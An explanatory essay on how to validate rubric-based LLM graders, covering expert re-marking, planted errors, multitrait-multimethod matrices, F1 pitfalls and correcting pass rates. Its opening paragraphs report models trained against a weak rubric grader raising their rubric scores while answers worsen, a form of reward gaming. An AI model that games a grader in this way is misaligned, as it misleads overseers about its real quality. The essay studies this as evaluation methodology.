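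Training on rubrics also makes models better, at least for a while. In the Scale AI study, the panel's score for the medical model trained with the weak grader rose before it declined slightly. The researchers also tested both medical models on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in the training. With the strong grader, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.316, an increase of nearly half. With the weak grader, it reached 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain, although the paper reports a quarter.

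HealthBench scores answers against a rubric, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better answer. When the panel models judged HealthBench answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model to the strong-grader model in 407 of 718 cases (57%), excluding prompts where either the rubric or the panel's overall verdict produced a tie. They rated the strong-grader model's answers more complete and about equally safe, but less accurate and much less concise. Someone who wants a thorough answer and has time to check it might reasonably prefer the strong-grader model.

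Tests with an answer key are more convincing because a lenient grader can't inflate their scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that ordinary rubric training in science raised accuracy on the GPQA science questions from 41.1% to 44.7% for its smaller model and from 42.9% to 49.8% for its larger one. On MedQA, which uses medical exam questions, the smaller medical model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.6% and the larger one's hardly changed. Fan and Yoon's method, which gives credit only for content an answer contains and can support, raised accuracy on PubMedQA, which uses questions about medical research, by 6 to 20.4 percentage points compared with training on a fixed grader. Their reward also included a question-answering test, so better rubric grading may not account for all of the gain.

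Training on an ordinary rubric also gave good results in writing. When two language models compared stories and other texts without a rubric, they almost always preferred those from the model trained this way. The researchers don't know why writing didn't show the decline they found in medicine.

Rubric data can also improve a model without training it to raise its rubric score. When the same researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate example answers that came with the medical rubrics, its appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3. GPQA accuracy fell by 5 points after the equivalent training in science, but imitation did not reward the model for finding easier ways to score well.

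## How to test whether a rule check measures adequacy

A validation study describes only the outputs it sampled, so a company that trains its chatbot on a rubric needs a new study afterwards. It will probably need several, because a sound decision based on a passed check depends on Kane's four inferences (scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision), and each study below tests one or two of them.

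| Study | Premise | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts re-mark the items | Scoring | Does the grader mark items as an expert would? |
| Repeat the check with other prompts, items and settings | Generalisation | Would another sample give much the same score? |
| Experts rate whole outputs without having seen the rubric | Extrapolation | How often is a passing output adequate? |
| Plant errors in good outputs | Scoring and extrapolation | Does the score fall when the work gets worse? |
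| Compare groups known to differ | Extrapolation | Does better work score higher? |
| Follow later outcomes | Extrapolation and decision | Do passing outputs lead to better results? |

### Re-marking the items

Experts test the scoring premise by marking the same items on the same outputs as the LLM grader, without seeing its marks. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the grader's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it.

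Separate rates for false passes and false failures are more useful than overall agreement. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, assembled short science answers from known parts, so the correct mark for every item was certain. Answers that lacked an item often included a sentence on the same subject that didn't satisfy it. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.72% of the marks wrong on the 180 answers with usable results. But it credited 10.4% of the absent items and rejected 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its mistakes were lenient. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five.

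Evaluators sometimes try to avoid using experts by calculating a reliability statistic from the grader's own marks. One such statistic, KR-20, measures how consistently a checklist's items rank the answers, but its value depends mostly on the set of answers. It was 0.522 with the grader's marks and 0.523 with perfect marks. In simulations, Zhu kept the grader's error rate fixed and moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers varied in quality.

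Agreement between two LLMs is no substitute for expert judgment either. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) justifies using GPT-4o as its only grader by its agreement with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (a kappa of 0.81 to 0.89 on four tasks), but both models could easily be lenient in the same way.

### Varying the prompts, items and versions

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLM graders scored 2,377 school essays in Portuguese and English. On the Brazilian exam essays, the graders' scores all had similar correlations with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the strictest and most lenient graders were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. All five model upgrades in the study changed how strict the grader was, by up to 133 points. If a company uses an LLM grader to test its chatbot against a fixed pass mark, an upgrade to the grader could make the pass rate jump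 without any change in the chatbot. Re-scoring the same 20 essays at intervals was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

The wording of the grader's instructions can matter too. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the ranking of graders by strictness stayed much the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) also varies the prompt, which is the right design. The paper treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a grader. Zhu objects to this because reliability also depends on how varied the scored samples are.

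A checklist's items are a sample of the items its author could have written. Using a standard statistical model, Zhu estimated that even with perfect marking, an answer's pass or fail on a ten-item checklist would match its result on the whole pool of possible items only 75% to 85% of the time, depending on the pass mark.

Like a word counter, a grader can come through all of these tests and still measure the wrong thing.

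### Rating whole outputs without the rubric

The most direct test of extrapolation is to ask experts for holistic judgements. The company with the overdose chatbot would draw replies at random from real use, including both passes and fails, and remove the scores and the model's name. Several clinicians who had never seen the rubric would each judge whether a reply was good enough to send and, if not, explain why. Comparing their verdicts with the original results would show how many passes and fails were false. Their reasons would help distinguish a grader's mistake from an item missing from the rubric. Clinicians who had read the rubric might look only for what it lists, which would make the study little more than another re-marking exercise.

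Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its rubric covered the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. Reading whole conversations turned up 30 recurring kinds of defect that reviewers confirmed, and 15 of them concerned things the rubric had no item for, such as keeping track of the cart or getting a clear confirmation before placing an order. In one test, the customer mentions a dairy allergy and, in the same message, asks to confirm an order already in the cart.

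The LLM grader often flagged such problems. In one set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the confirmation step, but the rubric had no item for them, so it recorded 113 as brand voice problems. A more accurate grader wouldn't have helped much, since the rubric needed new items. Zhang and colleagues counted only recurring defects, so we can't tell from their study what share of conversations were adequate. Studies of this kind also can't detect faults that all the reviewers overlook.

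### Planted errors and groups known to differ

Planting errors, as the HealthBench experiments did, tests whether worse work gets a lower score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a useful control in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Some of their edits to scientific claims changed only the presentation, such as the formatting or the order of clauses, and shouldn't have affected the verdict. Others made the claim go further than its evidence, and human annotators decided which edits did so.

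Seven LLM graders kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. An evaluator needs both figures, because a grader that passes everything would score 100% on the harmless edits and 0% on the others. The graders were about 12 percentage points better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more cases than edits that made it sound more certain. Planting errors is a very efficient way to find a blind spot, but it only covers errors somebody thinks to plant, and it can't measure how often a real system makes them.

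Another option is to run the check on work known to differ in quality. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) used physicians' answers to HealthBench questions as the good group and, as the bad group, answers a model wrote to fit the rubrics of other, randomly chosen questions. Rubrics written for each question picked out the physicians' answers more often than general rubrics, whose items often passed both answers.

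Failing such an easy test is strong evidence against a check, but passing it is much weaker evidence in the check's favor. A rubric that distinguishes a physician's answer from a strange one may still fail to distinguish safe advice from advice with one wrong dose. The groups may also differ in ways unrelated to quality, as the constructed legal memos differed in length.

### Predicting what happens later

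Where outcomes are known, evaluators can use them to test both a rubric and the experts. The company could compare how soon users got treatment after passing and failing replies. But if it blocks every failing reply, it won't have any outcomes for failing replies. A restaurant guide could solve this by sending out a random sample of failing recommendations, but a service for people who have taken an overdose can't, because a bad reply could put them in danger.

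A weak correlation with later behaviour may mean only that the behaviour is hard to measure, so it helps to have a second measure of the same behaviour for comparison. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.09 between models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves and people's ratings of how the models behaved. LLM ratings of the same behaviour correlated at 0.51 with the human ratings, so the behaviour did vary in a way that a valid questionnaire could have predicted. With 25 models, the correlation for any single trait is uncertain by roughly 0.4 in either direction.

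### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A rubric's safety scores may correlate with experts' safety ratings because both reflect safety, or because both reflect something more general, such as whether the reply makes a good impression. Campbell and Fiske (1959) describe a way to distinguish these explanations in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treat every test as a "trait-method unit" because a test's scores reflect both the quality being measured and the method used to measure it. Separating the two requires measuring at least two qualities with at least two methods.

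The table below uses invented figures for a set of replies scored for safety and completeness, both with a rubric and by a panel of experts. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations.

| | Rubric: safety | Rubric: completeness | Experts: safety | Experts: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric: safety | (0.90) | | | |
| Rubric: completeness | 0.30 | (0.90) | | |
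| Experts: safety | **0.65** | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Experts: completeness | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.35 | (0.80) |

The bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same quality, and they should be well above zero. They should also be higher than the two correlations of 0.20, where both the quality and the method differ. A harder test is whether they exceed the 0.30 and 0.35, where different qualities are measured by the same method. This table passes all three tests. Campbell and Fiske's fourth test, that the qualities should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used, requires at least three qualities.

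A shared-method effect looks like this:

| | Rubric: safety | Rubric: completeness | Experts: safety | Experts: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric: safety | (0.90) | | | |
| Rubric: completeness | 0.80 | (0.90) | | |
| Experts: safety | **0.35** | 0.32 | (0.80) | |
| Experts: completeness | 0.33 | **0.40** | 0.40 | (0.80) |

The rubric's safety and completeness scores now largely overlap, with a correlation of 0.80. The safety score correlates with the experts' safety ratings at 0.35, barely higher than its 0.33 correlation with their completeness ratings. The grader may form one impression of each reply and use it for both scores, or both scores may depend on the reply's length. Someone who saw only the 0.35 might conclude that the rubric is a weak but valid measure of safety.

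Campbell and Fiske found worse tables in real data. In a study from the 1930s, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. Their ratings of different qualities correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, not far below the ratings' reliabilities. The ratings correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same qualities. That test was very unreliable, which explains some of the low correlations, but not why the children's ratings of honesty and courtesy were so alike.

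Psychologists call this spread of one impression across several ratings a halo effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the effect is stronger in LLM graders than in trained people, and asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved it. A company whose results look like the second table could start by separating the requests.

If the rubric and the experts both give higher scores to long replies, every correlation between them rises, including the bold ones. Comparing the bold figures with their neighbours allows for that. But if a danger is missing from both the rubric and the experts' judgements, the matrix will not reveal the omission.

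### The case of *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*

Campbell and Fiske also placed reliability and validity on a single scale. Reliability is agreement between measures that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measures that are as different as possible. This scale helps interpret a recent validation study by Forum AI, which turns expert interviews into automated evaluations.

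In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) asked senior experts how they judge AI answers about the news and wrote up their reasoning as standards. One standard sorts each cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial. Another flags state-controlled outlets, and a third tests whether an answer is roughly neutral. Two other experts then applied the standards independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers aimed for a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67 for agreement between the two experts, and an F1 score above 0.70 for the LLM grader against the final labels.

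| Label | Agreement between experts | Grader's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The grader cleared its threshold every time, while the experts narrowly missed theirs on political lean.

F1 combines the share of the grader's positive labels that are right with the share of true positives that it finds. Applied to a pass-or-fail check, it is

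$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{adequate passes}}{2 \times \text{adequate passes} + \text{false passes} + \text{false fails}}.$$

The invented check from the start of this discussion, with 500 adequate passes, 200 false passes and 100 false fails, has an F1 of 1,000/1,300, or 0.77. That is above 0.70 even though the check passes half of the inadequate outputs. A check that passed every output would score 0.75. Goldfarb and colleagues largely avoid this problem by averaging F1 over all the categories, weighted by size. Under that method, the invented check would score 0.69.

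The 0.70 threshold is for agreement in scoring between the grader and experts who were applying the same standards. This agreement is close to the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's scale, and raising the threshold to 0.95 wouldn't change that. If an answer cited an article in a respected journal for a claim the article doesn't make, the experts and the grader would both correctly label the source "scholarly". Forum AI plans to cover factual accuracy separately, but the same problem would come up with anything else the standards leave out.

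The study's interviews give some reason to think the standards cover much of what experts care about. The researchers also compared the grader's and experts' scores for the sourcing of whole answers. The rank correlation was only 0.37, compared with 0.76 for ranking individual sources, though averaging over an answer's citations may leave little variation to detect. The experts' score for each answer was an average of scores for its citations, not a separate judgement of the whole answer.

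Forum AI could test adequacy by showing complete answers to editors who had never seen the standards and asking whether they would publish those answers. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might have set different targets, and they plan to test this.

### Carrying the error rates to new outputs

Even a good study of passes and fails can mislead when the mix of outputs changes. In the invented example, 500 of the 600 adequate outputs passed, so the check's sensitivity is 0.83. Of the 400 inadequate outputs, 200 failed, so its specificity is 0.50. If a share $\theta$ of outputs is adequate, the share of passes that are adequate is

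$$\frac{0.83\,\theta}{0.83\,\theta + 0.50\,(1-\theta)}.$$

For 1,000 outputs, this gives:

| Adequate outputs | Adequate passes | False passes | Pass rate | Share of passes that are adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 750 | 50 | 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 500 | 200 | 70% | 71% |
| 30% | 250 | 350 | 60% | 42% |

The same check is highly trustworthy in the top row but barely trustworthy in the bottom one. This difference is hard to detect from the pass rate, which falls by only 20 points while the share of adequate outputs falls by 60.

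Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend working backwards from the pass rate $p$ with a correction from epidemiology:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

A pass rate of 60% gives a corrected rate of 0.10/0.33, or 30%, which is right. But dividing by 0.33 triples any error in the pass rate. With a weak check or few labels, the results can be absurd. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three negative labels for one of its catalogues, and three of that catalogue's four corrected rates were below zero.

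The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same for the new outputs. They didn't for System B, the invented rival that also passed 70% of the time. Using System A's error rates, the formula would estimate that 60% of B's outputs were adequate, when 35% were.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which an LLM grader marked biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The denominator in the formula was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind.

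Each system and each new kind of output therefore needs some expert labels of its own. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied error rates measured on 164 labelled pairs of items from scientific reviews to 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs that matched one human reviewer's item with another's, and the paper describes the assumption that the rates transfer to such pairs as plausible but untested.

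### When reviewers find no false passes

Suppose clinicians review 300 randomly chosen passing replies and find nothing wrong with any of them. They can then say with 95% confidence only that at most about 1% of passing replies are inadequate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a shortcut for calculating this limit, which is about $3/n$ after $n$ cases without a complication. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 reviews with no inadequate replies. Finding one inadequate reply among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

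*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no events" reported to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If the clinicians notice only half of the false passes, 300 reviews that find none are compatible with a false-pass rate of about 2%.

### Screening, ranking and release

How much of this evidence an evaluator needs depends on how the check will be used, and screening requires the least. Suppose experts have time to read 300 of the 1,000 outputs in the invented example. If they read 300 at random, they would find about 120 inadequate ones. If they read the 300 that failed the check, they would find 200. Even a mediocre check is therefore useful for screening, provided that someone also samples the outputs that passed, which include the other 200 inadequate ones.

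A grader that is too strict can still rank systems correctly if it is equally strict with all of them. But when two systems are close, small differences in the grader's errors can reverse their order. On mathematics questions, Fiedler's two models were 0.3 points apart, but the same grader's raw marks put the slightly better one 4.6 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded a tie. An evaluator who can't afford expert labels for each system should treat small gaps as ties.

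A release decision depends on how good the outputs are in absolute terms, so it needs all four premises. Calibrating the grader can help with the pass mark. In Sunkavalli's study, adjusting graders against human-scored essays cut the worst share of false fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%, though the graders still disagreed with people about individual essays. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a statistical test for certifying a model with an imperfect grader, but leaves safety for future work because people disagree about the correct labels. It also notes that its approximations may be poor when failures are rare, which is common in safety.

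Evaluators should also check that the release rule uses the score. Zhang and colleagues found that nobody had connected the rubric to the coffee company's rule, which stopped a release only if the chatbot crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed requirement. The rule flagged none of the 220 conversations, although the grader had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them.

Expert time is the main resource this test requires. One rubric in *EXPERTLONGBENCH* took more than 10 hours of expert time to write. If three clinicians each spend ten minutes on a reply, reviewing 300 replies takes 150 hours of their combined time.

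When a check is weak, experts' labels give a more precise estimate on their own than when they are used to correct a huge number of automated marks. If experts label the 1,000 outputs in the invented example, their verdicts alone estimate the share of adequate outputs to within about 3 percentage points. Using the same labels to correct the check's marks on an unlimited number of further outputs gives a margin of about 8 points. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. None of the seven LLM graders they tested there was accurate enough to improve on a purely human estimate from the same labels, though one was on an easier benchmark.

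It makes sense to run the check on every reply and have experts read the failures and a random sample of the passes. The company should repeat the blinded study whenever it retrains the chatbot, changes the grader or takes on a new group of users. If it can run only one study, it should have clinicians rate whole replies rather than re-mark the items.
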